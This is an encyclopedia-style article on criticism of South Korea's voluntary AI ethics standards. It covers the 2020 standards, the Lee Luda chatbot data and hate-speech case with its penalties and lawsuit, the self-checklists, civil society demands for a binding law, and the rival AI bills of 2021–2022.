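# Criticism of South Korea's voluntary approach to AI ethics

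## The 2020 ethics standards and the choice of self-regulation

Since 2020 South Korea's government has relied on companies to follow its AI ethics rules voluntarily. On 23 December 2020 it adopted the "human-centred AI ethics standards" (the 2020 ethics standards), a short text of three principles and ten requirements for everyone who develops, supplies or uses AI. No court or authority can enforce it. Civil society groups and some scholars objected that such rules depend on companies' goodwill, carry no penalties and leave harmed people without a remedy, and they called for a binding law. The dispute grew within weeks, when the startup Scatter Lab withdrew its chatbot Lee Luda, and continued over the checklists companies later used to assess themselves. It continued after the AI Basic Act, a general AI law, took effect in January 2026. In May 2026 the government drafted new ethics principles,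 which carry on the intent of the 2020 text, according to Asia Economy's *Draft of National AI Ethics Principles Unveiled*. The version it announced in August also lacks legal force, as The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026) reported.

Under self-regulation, companies set or apply the rules themselves, and no regulator can penalise them for failing to. Binding rules are legal duties that an authority or a court can enforce. The joint ministries' *인공지능 법·제도·규제 정비 로드맵* (2020), the government's plan for AI legislation, includes an example of such enforcement from 2020, when the competition authority fined a platform company for favouring its own services in shopping search results and ordered it to change its conduct. The 2020 ethics standards partly mix the two models, since the state wrote the rules and left companies to apply them.

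### From the 2018 charter to the National Strategy

Korean ministries began to review policy on "intelligent information technologies", a term that included AI, around 2016. Park, Cho and Lim (2024), in *A Tough Balancing Act*, trace the ethics rules to a December 2016 master plan, in which the ministries listed an ethical and legislative framework among their main tasks. In 2018, the Ministry of Science and ICT, the Information Culture Forum and the National Information Society Agency jointly issued a charter and guidelines with four principles: publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency. They made developers, providers and users responsible for these principles. Park and colleagues call them Korea's first official ethics principles in the field, and note that their content is now in Article 62 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatisation, a general statute on digital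 policy.

In the spring of 2020, *The Threat of AI and Our Response* (Hwang and Park, 2020) listed seven Korean documents that qualified as AI ethics charters, including a draft robot ethics charter from the commerce ministry (2007) and an algorithm charter from the internet company Kakao (January 2018). South Korea therefore already had several statements of principle when work on the national standards began, but the Science ministry thought the country lacked a single text, specific to AI, for the whole of government and society.

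The 2020 ethics standards originated in the National Strategy for AI, which the cabinet took up on 17 December 2019. The strategy was mainly a plan for growth, with the slogan "Beyond IT Power towards AI Power". Two of its sections covered building an AI industry and spreading the use of AI. The third, on "human-centred AI", promised ethics standards in line with international norms. Park and colleagues observe that the strategy did not specify what the standards should contain or how anyone should apply them, and until then policymakers had worried more that early regulation would stifle innovation than that AI would do harm.

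### Three principles and ten requirements

The Ministry of Science and ICT (2020) published the finished standards with a press release explaining their status. Their supreme value is "humanity", which means that AI should be useful to people and should preserve human character rather than damage it. Below this value are three basic principles. Human dignity means that people have a worth no machine can replace, and that AI must not harm life or mental and physical health. The public good of society means that AI should serve the well-being of as many people as possible and remain accessible to vulnerable groups. The third principle, that technology should keep to its purpose, means that AI must remain a tool for human life and be developed and used ethically.

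The ten requirements turn these principles into somewhat more definite expectations.

| Requirement | What it asks of developers, suppliers and users |
|---|---|
| Human rights | Respect the rights in international human rights law; do not infringe rights and freedoms |
| Privacy | Protect privacy at every stage; try to minimise misuse of personal data |
| Diversity | Minimise bias by sex, age, disability, region, race, religion or nationality; try to spread the benefits |
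| Prevention of harm | Do not use AI to injure people; try to prepare for its risks |
| Public benefit | Use AI for the common interest as well as private happiness |
| Solidarity | Consider relations between groups and future generations; try to cooperate internationally |
| Data management | Use data only for its purpose; manage data quality so as to minimise bias |
| Accountability | Try to limit harm by naming a responsible party; make clear who answers for what |
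| Safety | Try to prevent dangers and to let users control a system that plainly errs |
| Transparency | Try to make AI explainable to a degree that suits the situation; tell people in advance about its use and risks |

Seven of the ten requirements contain at least one sentence that obliges people only to "make efforts". The drafters also declined to rank the requirements. Where two conflict, as privacy and transparency may, the drafters recommended that the people affected keep talking until they find a compromise.

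The ministry openly described the standards as "a moral norm and a voluntary norm", as opposed to a binding law or directive. The preface gives the interests of industry as a reason for this form. In Park and colleagues' translation, the aim is "creating a self-regulatory environment in the industrial and economic sectors" that does not constrain research or industrial growth, or put unfair burdens on companies that pursue legitimate profits. The three scholars found the principles themselves conventional, close to what other governments and firms had already published. They thought the Korean text differed in its open commitment to promoting the industry through self-regulation, an approach they call "promote-first, regulate-later".

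A voluntary norm can still influence conduct. When the draft came out, the law firm Shin & Kim told its clients in *과학기술정보통신부 국가 인공지능 윤리기준 발표* (2020) that the text presupposed voluntary compliance, but that businesses should pay attention to it because it set the direction for AI development across the country. That is a reasonable view of how such documents work in a state with an active industrial policy. However, it is a prediction, and it gives a company with little interest in the government's favour no particular reason to comply.

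### The government's reasons

The fullest official defence of self-regulation is in the ministries' joint roadmap, dated 24 December 2020, one day after the standards. The roadmap contains 30 tasks and is based on the work of 40 academics and lawyers who met 29 times between March and September. The ministries decided that, as a general rule, non-binding standards and self-regulation should come first, even when the purpose is to reduce bias, invasions of privacy or misuse.

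South Korea chose self-regulation partly because of uncertainty about AI, which was changing quickly. A statute written in 2020 would have had to fix definitions and duties for systems that nobody could yet describe. The ministries chose "ethics standards" over "law", citing the changing technology, researchers' autonomy and the need for social consensus. According to Park and colleagues, Korean officials had also used international meetings to voice doubts about strict early obligations against risks that some considered ill-defined. Most of the agreements Korea was helping to negotiate also relied on voluntary compliance. The European Union had announced plans to legislate for high-risk AI in a February 2020 white paper, but had not yet passed a law.

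The ministries also feared for a young industry. They argued that direct government regulation of algorithms would shrink development and reduce the benefits of AI, so companies should evaluate and supervise their own systems, with internal audits that the state would recommend but not require. They also worried that disclosure rules might force a company to reveal trade secrets when explaining its algorithm. There was also a commercial argument for ethics standards. The standards' entry in the OECD's policy database, *Human-Centered National Guidelines for AI Ethics*, presents social trust as a way to help the industry through its growing stage. On this view, firms have their own motive to behave well because they want customers to accept their products.

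The Science ministry also wanted flexibility, with general principles from which hospitals, banks or schools could develop detailed rules of their own, and a text that it could revise as new problems came up. Amending a statute takes longer, which would matter to a ministry that expected to get some details wrong.

The uncertainty seems the strongest of these reasons and the fear of stifling development the weakest, at least as the joint ministries presented it, because they offered no evidence that regulating algorithms reduces their development. Park and colleagues describe the effect of regulation on innovation as hotly debated. They say regulation can raise costs and discourage risk-taking, but can also create the trust that a market needs, so its effect depends on the country and its circumstances.

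The government already had the legal means to act. Article 21 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatisation let the Science minister issue binding technical standards for operators of AI closely related to life and physical safety. The roadmap gives an emergency stop switch and compulsory access logs as examples. The ministry had put off issuing any standards, citing the level of the technology and the maturity of the market, and now aimed to do so in late 2022. Self-regulation was therefore a decision about timing as much as about principle, and the ministries did not apply it everywhere. The roadmap also included a plan to amend the Personal Information Protection Act in 2021 so that people could demand an explanation of an automated decision about them and object to it.

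### How the ministry drafted the standards

A voluntary norm carries no penalty for breaking it, so its authority depends a good deal on whether the people it addresses accept it as their own. The drafting therefore matters more than it would for an ordinary regulation.

In April 2020 the Science ministry set up a research group of specialists in AI and ethics. The group compared existing codes (25, according to the roadmap), related the results to moral philosophy and wrote a first draft. Three months of consultation with experts from universities, companies and civic groups followed. On 27 November the ministry and the Korea Information Society Development Institute, a state research institute, published the draft. Jo's *Ministry of Science and ICT Unveils 'Human-Centered' National AI Ethics Guidelines* reported that a public hearing would be held on 7 December and that comments would be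 accepted by email until 15 December. The Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which coordinated AI policy, received the final text on 23 December. The public thus had 18 days to respond to a document that experts had discussed for months, and the ministry had eight days to consider the comments.

According to the Ministry of Science and ICT, experts and citizens asked for practical measures during the consultation. The ministry promised separate checklists for developers, suppliers and users, and a programme of ethics education. Jo reported that the minister, Choi Ki-young, had already announced such checklists when the draft came out, so the plan predated the public hearing.

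The final wording on transparency gives companies much discretion. They should "make efforts" to provide a level of explanation that fits the situation, taking into account conflicts with other principles. They have a firmer duty to tell people beforehand that a product uses AI and what risks it may bring.

### An earlier objection from the human rights commission

The question of whether to protect rights by statute predated the draft. In November 2019 the lawmaker Kim Kyung-jin introduced a bill to promote the AI industry by requiring the state to plan for and support it. The National Human Rights Commission of Korea (the human rights commission), a state body that investigates complaints and issues recommendations, gave its opinion on the bill on 2 April 2020. The opinion appears in the commission's collection of decisions on information rights, *정보인권 결정례집 2002~2020* (2020).

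The commission objected that the bill contained nothing about human rights, although it would probably become the basic law for the sector. It did not object to promoting AI. To illustrate the danger, it described cases from the United States. An Amazon recruiting tool trained on the records of mostly male applicants had marked women down, and the sentencing tool COMPAS had rated Black defendants up to 77 per cent more likely to commit violent crimes in future. The commission also pointed to deepfake pornography, citing press reports that a quarter of the victims worldwide were Korean female entertainers.

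The commission proposed a new Article 3 that would require the state, local governments and AI businesses to protect basic rights and dignity in the AI industry and to prevent discrimination and bias at every stage from development to use. It also wanted the government's basic plan for the industry to include a section on human rights, to give the principle some effect. It defended putting such duties in a promotion law by arguing that protection has to start with the people who design and build the systems. It added that other Korean laws promoting an industry or technology already open with similar principles.

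The commission's request was modest. The proposed article carried no penalty, and the commission acknowledged that people might disagree over whether to protect rights by statute or by self-regulation. But the article would have placed the duty in an act of parliament, where a court could at least refer to it. Park's *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation* reported that the bill lapsed at the end of the legislative term. The non-binding standards came out that December without an accompanying statute on AI and human rights.

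### No supervisor, penalty or remedy

The 2020 ethics standards cover much of what the commission wanted. Human rights come first among the ten requirements, and a separate requirement addresses discrimination. However, the standards do not appoint a body to check compliance or provide for fines or orders against companies that breach a requirement. The section on implementation proposes only further discussion among stakeholders and a plan for checklists. Nearly two years later, in September 2022, the OECD database still listed the policy as not evaluated.

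The accountability requirement asks designers, providers and users to make clear who is responsible, but it gives people harmed by an AI system no place to complain and no claim to compensation. The Consumers Union of Korea had already included relief for damage among the eight principles of its consumer bill of rights for AI, published in November 2020. The ministries themselves wrote in their roadmap that victims could end up bearing the loss when the user of an AI system was not at fault, and that it was unclear whether the Product Liability Act covered AI software. They scheduled a review of the liability rules for 2023 or later.

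## The Lee Luda chatbot and the first demands for legal rules

Scatter Lab released the chatbot Lee Luda on 23 December 2020, the day the government adopted the ethics standards. The company had built it before the standards existed, so its failings are weak evidence that such standards cannot change a developer's conduct. However, Korean charters had contained similar principles since 2018. The case is more useful for comparing what voluntary and binding rules could do after the harm had happened, and critics of self-regulation based their first demands for legal rules on it.

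### A chatbot made from private messages

Scatter Lab's earlier business was analysing relationships. Users of its app Science of Love submitted their conversations from KakaoTalk, the messaging app that over 90 per cent of South Koreans use. They received a report on whether the other person liked them, based on clues such as how quickly that person replied. A report cost around $4.50, according to Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics*. A second app, Text At, also collected KakaoTalk messages.

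Scatter Lab reused these messages to train its algorithms and to fill a database of replies. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* gives the official figures as about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users for training, and about 100 million messages from women in their twenties for the database. The trained model interpreted what a user wrote, and the program then picked a reply from the database. The first Lee Luda therefore sent strangers lines that real women had typed to someone else, rather than composing its own, and any name or address left in the database could appear in a reply.

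Scatter Lab gave the chatbot the persona of a 20-year-old female student. It filtered out material that did not fit, such as talk of military service.

The apps' privacy policies listed "new service development" among the purposes of collecting data, and the company treated a user's login as consent. The other person in each conversation had not agreed to anything and, as Oh points out, had no way of knowing about the data collection.

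### Launch and withdrawal

Lee Luda ran on Facebook Messenger and attracted more than 750,000 users in about three weeks. On 30 December 2020, a post about sexualising the chatbot appeared on Arca.live, a male-dominated forum. Users of such forums shared guides to getting sexual replies from it. Scatter Lab issued a defensive statement on 8 January 2021 and kept the service running.

By then users were also circulating screenshots of abusive remarks. Lim reported in *'Iruda' Engulfed in Discrimination and Hate Controversy* that Lee Luda answered a question about sexual minorities with "I find that hateful" and said of Black people that "they look disgusting". It also gave hostile replies about disabled people and pregnant women. Because the program chose its replies from existing sentences, some of these lines may have been about something else in the original conversations. Scatter Lab has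 not published the data, so outsiders cannot check. Other users saw real names, home addresses and bank account details in the replies.

The company suspended the service on 11 January and apologised for the chatbot's discriminatory remarks. It maintained that its use of data had stayed within its privacy policy and that it had already removed names and numbers, and regretted only that it had not explained this well enough to users. It later admitted that it had failed to protect personal data in files it had shared on GitHub, a public site for computer code (Cho, *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy*). On 15 January it decided to discard the response database and the language model once the official investigations were over (Koo, *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*). It would delete the original messages only for users who asked.

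### What the civil society groups asked for

Four organisations responded on 13 January by jointly urging the Personal Information Protection Commission (the privacy commission), which enforces the Personal Information Protection Act, to investigate Scatter Lab and punish it severely. They were Lawyers for a Democratic Society (Minbyun), the civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, the digital rights group Korean Progressive Network (Jinbonet), and the Institute for Digital Rights.

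The groups argued that the company had already broken the law, because the Act required separate consent for each item, which a login could not provide. They also wanted new laws, arguing that compliance with ethics "should not rely on goodwill but requires realistic and clear legal norms" (*Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation*, translated by Choi). They warned that companies which treated personal information purely as an economic resource would produce AI that the public could not trust. The government had expected companies to behave well because they needed customers' trust, but Scatter Lab had used that trust to collect its customers' private messages as data.

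Later in January, three of the groups filed a complaint with the privacy commission, this time also blaming the government. In 2020 the National Assembly had amended the Act to let companies process pseudonymised data (data with the identifying details removed or replaced) for scientific research without consent. The groups said people's rights over their data had become "incidental damage" in the push for a big data industry, according to The Korea Herald's *AI chatbot mired in legal dispute over data collection* (2021).

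On 3 February the four organisations and a coalition campaigning for an anti-discrimination act petitioned the human rights commission. They asked it to investigate and to recommend compensation for the people whose data the company had used. Lee, in *Preventing the Abuse of Artificial Intelligence Technology*, listed the changes in policy that they wanted the commission to recommend:

- an effective system of impact assessments, together with audits
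- an equality act, as a basis for regulating discrimination by AI
- a right to refuse profiling and automated decisions
- revised rules on pseudonymised data and consent, with procedures for redress
- guidelines that companies would have to follow when they use AI

The groups wanted legal duties in several areas of law, mostly data protection and equality law, where a regulator or court could apply them. None of their demands was for a general AI law. Audits and redress would have provided the supervision and remedy that the 2020 ethics standards lacked.

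### The privacy commission's decision

The privacy commission decided the case on 28 April 2021, about 100 days after it began investigating. It found eight violations of the Act, ordered Scatter Lab to correct its practices and imposed 103.3 million won (about $92,900) in penalties. This was the first time the commission had penalised an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. A surcharge accounted for 55.5 million won of this and administrative fines for the other 47.8 million, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). Oh's figure of 133 million won is a mistake.

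Scatter Lab's main violation was using people's messages without proper consent. The commission found that the company had used them beyond the purpose for which it collected them, because nobody reading "new service development" in the terms of a dating advice app could have expected their messages to end up in a public chatbot. It also found that the company had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses before training the model, which seems inconsistent with the company's assurances in January.

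Scatter Lab could not rely on the 2020 exemption for scientific research either. According to Park and colleagues, the commission ruled this out because the company had not done enough to pseudonymise the conversations, and because sending whole sentences from them to the public through a chatbot was not research.

In a separate violation, Scatter Lab published AI models on GitHub from October 2019 to January 2021 along with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages, which contained 22 first names and 34 place names and revealed people's sex and relationships. The company had also collected data from about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent: 120,000 through Science of Love, 48,000 through Text At and 39,000 through Lee Luda.

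The commission's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said that even the experts had disagreed and that the debate had been more intense than ever.

The penalty was also small, at about 172 won (15 US cents) for each person whose messages the company used. It was less than 2 per cent of the 6.4 billion won that, according to Oh, Scatter Lab had raised from investors. The Act had been in force since 2011 but had not stopped the company from publishing users' messages for more than a year. In this instance, binding law was no better than ethics charters at preventing harm, but it allowed an authority to investigate, order changes and impose a penalty afterwards.

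In *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*, Park (2021), a partner at a law firm, expected the decision to burden any company that needs large amounts of training data. He argued that it is practically impossible to find and remove every personal detail in free text such as chat messages, and that a company cannot easily tell how much removal is enough. He suggested that the law should not punish a company that misses something without intent or gross negligence. Like the petitioners, he wanted legislation, but he wanted it to define and permit fair uses of data.

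### The users' damages suit

About 400 people sued Scatter Lab in January 2021 over the use of their data. They also asked the Seoul Eastern District Court to make the company preserve as evidence the database it planned to discard.

The court ruled in their favour on 12 June 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court found that the company had failed to obtain clear and meaningful consent. It rejected the company's arguments that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that training the chatbot counted as scientific research. The awards ranged from 100,000 to 400,000 won per person, or roughly $70 to $290. Lee (2025) reported in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* that Scatter Lab had appealed, so the ruling is not final.

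The plaintiffs did have a legal remedy, and it was worth far more to each of them than the regulator's penalty. But they waited more than four years for a first judgment, and they were a tiny fraction of the 600,000 people whose messages Scatter Lab had used.

### No sanction for the discriminatory remarks

The regulator's penalties and the court's awards concerned personal data, not Lee Luda's remarks about lesbians, Black people and disabled people, although those remarks had done much to turn the public against the chatbot.

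The main attempt to have an authority deal with the remarks was a petition to the human rights commission, which dismissed it on 30 July 2021. The commission reasoned that it had no power to investigate hate speech by Lee Luda because the chatbot is not a person. It also declined to examine whether state bodies, including the Science ministry and the privacy commission, had neglected a duty to protect people. This account comes from the petitioners, as reported in Lee's *Human Rights Commission "Cannot Investigate Hate Speech"*. They called the decision an evasion and accused the commission of misunderstanding both AI and responsibility, since a company had designed the chatbot, chosen its data and put it on the market.

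The petitioners had a point, but the commission probably faced a more basic obstacle than the one it cited. It later dismissed an unrelated petition about a well-known author's remarks on a presidential candidate's wife. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Human Rights Commission Dismisses Petition Over Yoo Simin's Remarks About Seol Nanyeong*, it held that only a state institution can commit a human rights violation within its remit, and that discrimination requires an actual disadvantage. On those criteria, it might have dismissed the Lee Luda petition even if a Scatter Lab employee had written the chatbot's remarks.

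Other laws offered little more protection. South Korea had laws against discrimination on particular grounds such as sex, disability and age, but no comprehensive anti-discrimination law. APC's *Controversial Cases on AI in Republic of Korea*, a summary of research on digital rights, says it is unclear whether the existing rules can effectively regulate discrimination by AI, and finds no legal means of restricting bias against a group rather than a specific individual. The rules therefore did not clearly cover Lee Luda's remarks, which insulted whole groups in private chats with people who might not belong to them. The petitioners wanted an equality act, but President Moon Jae-in's administration left office in May 2022 without passing an anti-discrimination law, according to Human Rights Watch's *South Korea*.

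The 2020 ethics standards did cover the remarks, under the requirement to minimise bias, but gave nobody the power to act on a breach.

The human rights commission had said it might take up the subject as a matter of policy. According to Cho, in *Human Rights Commission Establishes AI Human Rights Guidelines*, it issued guidelines on AI and human rights in May 2022, again as recommendations. The guidelines prohibit discrimination and call for impact assessments, and the commission recommended that the government follow them and amend the relevant laws.

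### The case for improving and relaunching

Others saw the affair as a failure to apply good guidelines. On 11 January 2021 the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association called on Scatter Lab to suspend the chatbot and release it again only after checking it against AI ethics guidelines and improving it. The association blamed careless selection and cleaning of the data. It also said that neither companies nor users yet understood the importance of AI ethics, and that sexually harassing a chatbot was certainly an ethical problem, even if it might not be a legal one.

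Scatter Lab largely followed this course. In early 2022 it announced ethics principles and policies on privacy and abuse. In August it replaced the principles with an "AI Chatbot Ethics Checklist", written with academics, lawyers, civic organisations and the Korea Information Society Development Institute, which had co-published the draft 2020 standards. The checklist follows the ten requirements of those standards. For its trials of a new version, the company added a model to detect abuse and a system of penalties to keep conversations safe. It reported that the chatbot's replies were on average 99.78 per cent free of toxic content.

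Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda 2.0 in October 2022. This version generates its own sentences, so it no longer repeats whole lines from private conversations. Park and colleagues think this change also makes the chatbot more likely to qualify for the research exemption. If they are right, the petitioners' demand for tighter rules on pseudonymised data mattered more after the relaunch than before.

This is fairly good evidence for self-regulation. The company worked hard to reduce abusive replies, though no authority had penalised it for them, and it used the national standards as its guide. However, it did so after a public scandal and a regulator's penalty on another matter, and while a lawsuit was pending. A company facing none of these pressures would have had much less reason to act.

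Oh criticizes the content of the checklist. Its only passage on sexual harassment is one sentence, in which Scatter Lab claims to have "seriously considered" the controversies and to be thinking about how to be a good influence. The rest treats the affair as an engineering problem of data handling and model training, and does not address the decision to present the chatbot as a young woman. Oh also argues that the checklist contradicts itself by calling Lee Luda a "precious friend" to its users in the opening but treating it as a technical tool in the body. The company's chief executive had compared the chatbot to an immature child that was still learning. Oh objects that such language takes responsibility away from the developers, and notes that the first version did not learn from its conversations after release.

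Oh closely examines the company's texts but does not assess how the relaunched chatbot behaves. The criticism poses a problem for both sides of the dispute over regulation. It suggests that a company writing its own ethics code will leave out its most embarrassing choices, but a legislator would struggle to turn an objection to a chatbot's gendered persona into an enforceable duty.

### Whether the case called for a new law

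Both sides could use the privacy commission's decision to support their case. Critics could argue that the binding Act, not the ethics standards, gave an authority the power to penalise Scatter Lab and gave users a claim to compensation. Those who saw no need for a new law could argue that South Korea already had the rules it needed, because a regulator had applied a general statute to a new technology and settled a disputed question in about 100 days.

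The second argument holds for the chatbot's use of personal data, but not for what it said. The privacy commission could act only because Scatter Lab had built the chatbot from personal information. If the company had trained it on text it was free to use, Lee Luda could have made the same remarks and the commission would have had no violation to penalise. The critics were therefore right that existing law left a gap. It is less clear that an AI law was the way to fill it, since their own petition proposed an equality act to address discrimination by AI.

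Park and colleagues write that the outcry led the government to put more emphasis on trustworthy AI, but that it continued to prefer flexible self-regulation to early legal controls. Companies responded with their own initiatives, but no common rules for the industry followed. When Yoon announced the penalties, even he hoped that the case would help AI companies "strengthen their self management and supervision", and his commission offered them a checklist to help them do this.

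## Self-checklists against a binding law, 2021 to 2024

In May 2021 the government and its critics responded to the Lee Luda case in opposite ways. On 13 May the Science ministry presented a strategy that left companies to check their own systems, with help from the state. On 24 May, 120 civil society groups called for an AI law with a national supervisor and a way to obtain redress. A week later the privacy commission published a checklist that combined existing legal duties with recommendations. Over the next three years lawmakers introduced bills that took one approach, the other, or both.

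### The strategy for trustworthy AI

The joint ministries' *신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략* (2021), or strategy for trustworthy AI, set out how the government would put the 2020 ethics standards into practice by 2025. It described three steps for a company with a new AI product. Developers would first follow a guidebook that turned principles such as safety into technical requirements. The company or a third party would then test the product against a list of verification items. Finally, an industry association would certify products that passed.

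Certification would be voluntary. The ministries reasoned that the market was young, that products varied widely and that companies such as Kakao and Naver were already writing their own principles. They would consider a government scheme only for fields such as medicine and transport, where a fault could kill people. To encourage companies to take part, they considered giving certified products preference in public purchasing. This would mainly have given companies that sell to the state a commercial reason to comply.

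The ministries illustrated the tests with a self-driving car, which they called high-risk, and a chatbot, which they called low-risk. The car had to pass five safety checks and the chatbot only one, on keeping abnormal data out of its training. This difference is sensible for physical safety, but the chatbot Lee Luda had harmed people in other ways only four months earlier. The ministries did recognise that chatbots raised ethical problems, and proposed trying certification first on chatbots and smart speakers.

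In its strategy, the government planned one new legal duty, to tell people in advance that a service uses high-risk AI. It left the rights to refuse such a service, demand an explanation and object to the result for "medium- to long-term" review. Cha's article *The Task Left by the 'Iruda Incident'* reported these rights as part of the plan, with objections to AI recruitment screening as an example, but the strategy commits the government only to the notice. A second article by Cha, *AI Ethics Triggered by 'Iruda'... Current Status of Overseas Regulations*, placed the Korean approach close to American self-regulation. The European Union had proposed its AI Act, with binding duties for high-risk systems, in April 2021.

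Some of the ministries' own evidence pointed towards legislation. They cited a December 2020 survey in which respondents thought that AI needed government regulation and that regulation would not hold the technology back. Public opinion cannot settle whether regulation would hold AI back, but the ministries again offered no evidence that it would. They also cited a 2020 survey of companies, whose most common worry about AI was legal responsibility for its decisions (23.1 per cent). Companies wanted the state to set clear rules on liability.

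The ministries also conceded that small companies often lacked the staff and money to write and follow ethics principles. They noted in a footnote that SoftBank had invested in Scatter Lab, which suggests money was not the only obstacle.

### How the privacy checklist works

The Personal Information Protection Commission's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Personal Information Protection Self-Checklist* (2021) is for developers and operators of AI who handle personal data. Its 16 items, divided into 54 checks, cover each stage from planning a system to destroying the data. The company answers each item "yes", "no" or "not applicable", before launch or while the service is running. It keeps the answers to itself, and nobody outside the company reviews them.

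Twelve of the items restate duties under the Personal Information Protection Act, and the commission labels them mandatory. Three are recommendations to design for privacy from the start, take further protective steps voluntarily, and watch for ethical problems such as discrimination. The remaining item, on assessing privacy impact, is mandatory for public institutions with large data files and recommended for private companies.

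If a company truthfully answers "no" to a mandatory item, it is breaking the law. The penalties come from the Act and apply whether or not the company uses the checklist. For example, a company that deliberately identifies people from pseudonymised data risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its total sales, and those responsible risk up to five years in prison. Answering "no" to a recommended item has no legal consequence.

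Suppose a company runs an app that, like Scatter Lab's, analyses users' messages to give relationship advice and treats a login as consent to its privacy policy. The company now wants to use the messages for a chatbot. Whether it may do so depends on four items.

| Item | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Did users validly consent? | No. A link to a policy that states a broad purpose is not enough |
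| 4 | Does the law allow collection without consent? | Almost certainly not. The app can give its advice without a chatbot |
| 6 | Does the new use fit the original purpose? | No. Improving the same app might fit, but a separate public chatbot does not |
| 7 | Can the company use pseudonymised messages for research instead? | Perhaps to develop the model, but hardly to run the service |

The company therefore has to ask its users again. It must say which messages it wants, which service's chatbot it will train on them, how long it will keep them and that users may refuse. If it chooses the research route, it has to remove details that identify the speaker or anyone mentioned in a conversation.

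The checklist is useful guidance because a company that reads it can no longer believe in good faith that a broadly worded privacy policy is enough. But a company that wants to rely on such a policy can still tick "yes" at item 3, and no one will discover the error unless someone complains or the commission investigates.

The checklist offers less protection against discriminatory remarks like Lee Luda's. They come under item 16, which is a recommendation, so a company that never tests its chatbot for bias can answer "no" and carry on. The privacy commission left the detailed criteria for judging discrimination to a later checklist from the Science ministry.

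### How far companies took up the checklists

The ministry developed that checklist with the Korea Information Society Development Institute so that planners and operators could check their own compliance with the 2020 ethics standards. In *생성형 AI의 개발 및 이용에 관한 규제의 필요성*, a law article on the need to regulate generative AI, Yang (2023) mentions that companies had applied the checklist to chatbots, writing tools and video, but does not say how many companies use it.

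Park and colleagues also report that the mobile carrier SK Telecom wrote a checklist for every stage of a product's life, Kakao set up a Technology Ethics Committee, and LG's research arm created a task force to write guidelines with ten affiliates. They see the government's influence in these internal rules, which closely resemble its own. Voluntary standards therefore changed what big companies wrote down and how they organised themselves, but this evidence does not show whether their products harmed fewer people as a result.

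### The declaration by 120 civil society groups

The groups' declaration of 24 May 2021 called for AI that respects human rights and complies with the law. Byoung-il Oh, the president of Jinbonet, described it in an article for APC, the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network to which Jinbonet belongs. The groups wanted an AI act with four elements:

- a national system for supervising AI
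- transparency and participation
- assessment and control of risks
- a mechanism for redress

Oh's article also describes cases and gaps in the law, some of them more recent than the declaration, that help to explain each demand.

The case for a national supervisor is that existing authorities can act only within their own fields. In February 2023 the Fair Trade Commission fined Kakao for manipulating its taxi-dispatch algorithm to favour its own taxis. The Commission could act because the manipulation harmed competitors. A recruitment system that marks down women harms no competitor and may involve no misuse of personal data. Defenders of the existing arrangement could reply that the Kakao fine shows general laws can work without an AI act.

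The critics cited the government's own handling of facial recognition data as a failure of transparency and participation. The Ministry of Justice and the Science ministry had given a private company such data on 170 million Koreans and foreigners, without their consent, to improve the immigration system at airports. The Science ministry had itself written the ethics standards, which included requirements on privacy and transparency. People who do not know that an authority is passing on their data cannot object or take part in the decision.

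Recruitment is the main example for risk assessment. Public institutions began using AI interviews and screening during the pandemic without properly verifying their risks or performance, and according to APC they have no data on either. No law required anyone to test training data for bias beforehand, or to keep records that would let an investigator trace a fault later. Without such records, a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination has little evidence to take to court.

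The missing data also limit the critics' case. APC treats it as an open question whether private companies' recruitment systems discriminate, and regulators punished the clearest misconduct in its article, by Kakao, Naver and Scatter Lab, under existing law. The missing data are a good reason to require assessments, but they are not evidence of how much harm a new law would prevent.

The groups' fourth demand was redress, because a penalty paid to the state does not help the person harmed. Scatter Lab's users could at least sue over their data. The groups wanted the AI act itself to provide a remedy when a biased algorithm denies someone a job or a loan.

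### The human rights commission's guidelines

Jinbonet's activists also worked through the human rights commission, taking part in the research for its AI guidelines of 11 May 2022. The guidelines included much of what the groups wanted but were non-binding, a form the groups had criticised. The activists then helped develop a tool for assessing the impact of AI on human rights, which the commission planned to release in 2024.

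### The rival bills of 2021

Six AI-related bills lapsed in May 2020 when the National Assembly's term ended, and by November 2021 members of the next Assembly had introduced nine more. Park and colleagues compare two of them, which had similar titles and the same stated aims of promoting AI and limiting its harms.

The Act on Artificial Intelligence, proposed on 19 July 2021, devoted almost three-quarters of its text to developing and using AI. A shorter chapter on trustworthiness required developers only to "endeavor" to achieve it and set no penalty for those who did not. The bill would have put the language of the ethics standards into law without making it much easier to enforce.

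The Act on Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence, proposed on 24 November, imposed specific duties on developers and operators and made relief for damage one of its basic principles. It added stricter rules for "high-risk AI", meaning AI with a significant effect on life, safety or fundamental rights. These rules gave users rights and provided for a committee to deliberate on such systems. The high-risk categories covered AI related to human life, biometric identification, major infrastructure, hiring and personnel evaluation, essential services such as emergency care and loan ratings, criminal investigation, and border control.

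The November bill was much closer to the civil society declaration, and it would have covered both recruitment software and facial recognition at airports. But none of its high-risk categories clearly fits a companion chatbot, so a law modelled on it might have dealt with the most serious uses of AI and still left Lee Luda subject only to the general duties.

### "Allow first, regulate later"

In 2022 another bill tried to combine the two approaches. It kept the category of high-risk AI but required operators only to notify people, and it made the government responsible for building the infrastructure for trustworthy AI. It also adopted "preferential permission and ex-post regulation" as a basic principle, which critics translate as "allow first, regulate later". Under this principle, companies may use a new technology, and the state deals with harmful effects when they appear. The wording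 came from Article 5-2 of the Framework Act on Administrative Regulation, so the bill's supporters were applying an existing rule about new technology to AI.

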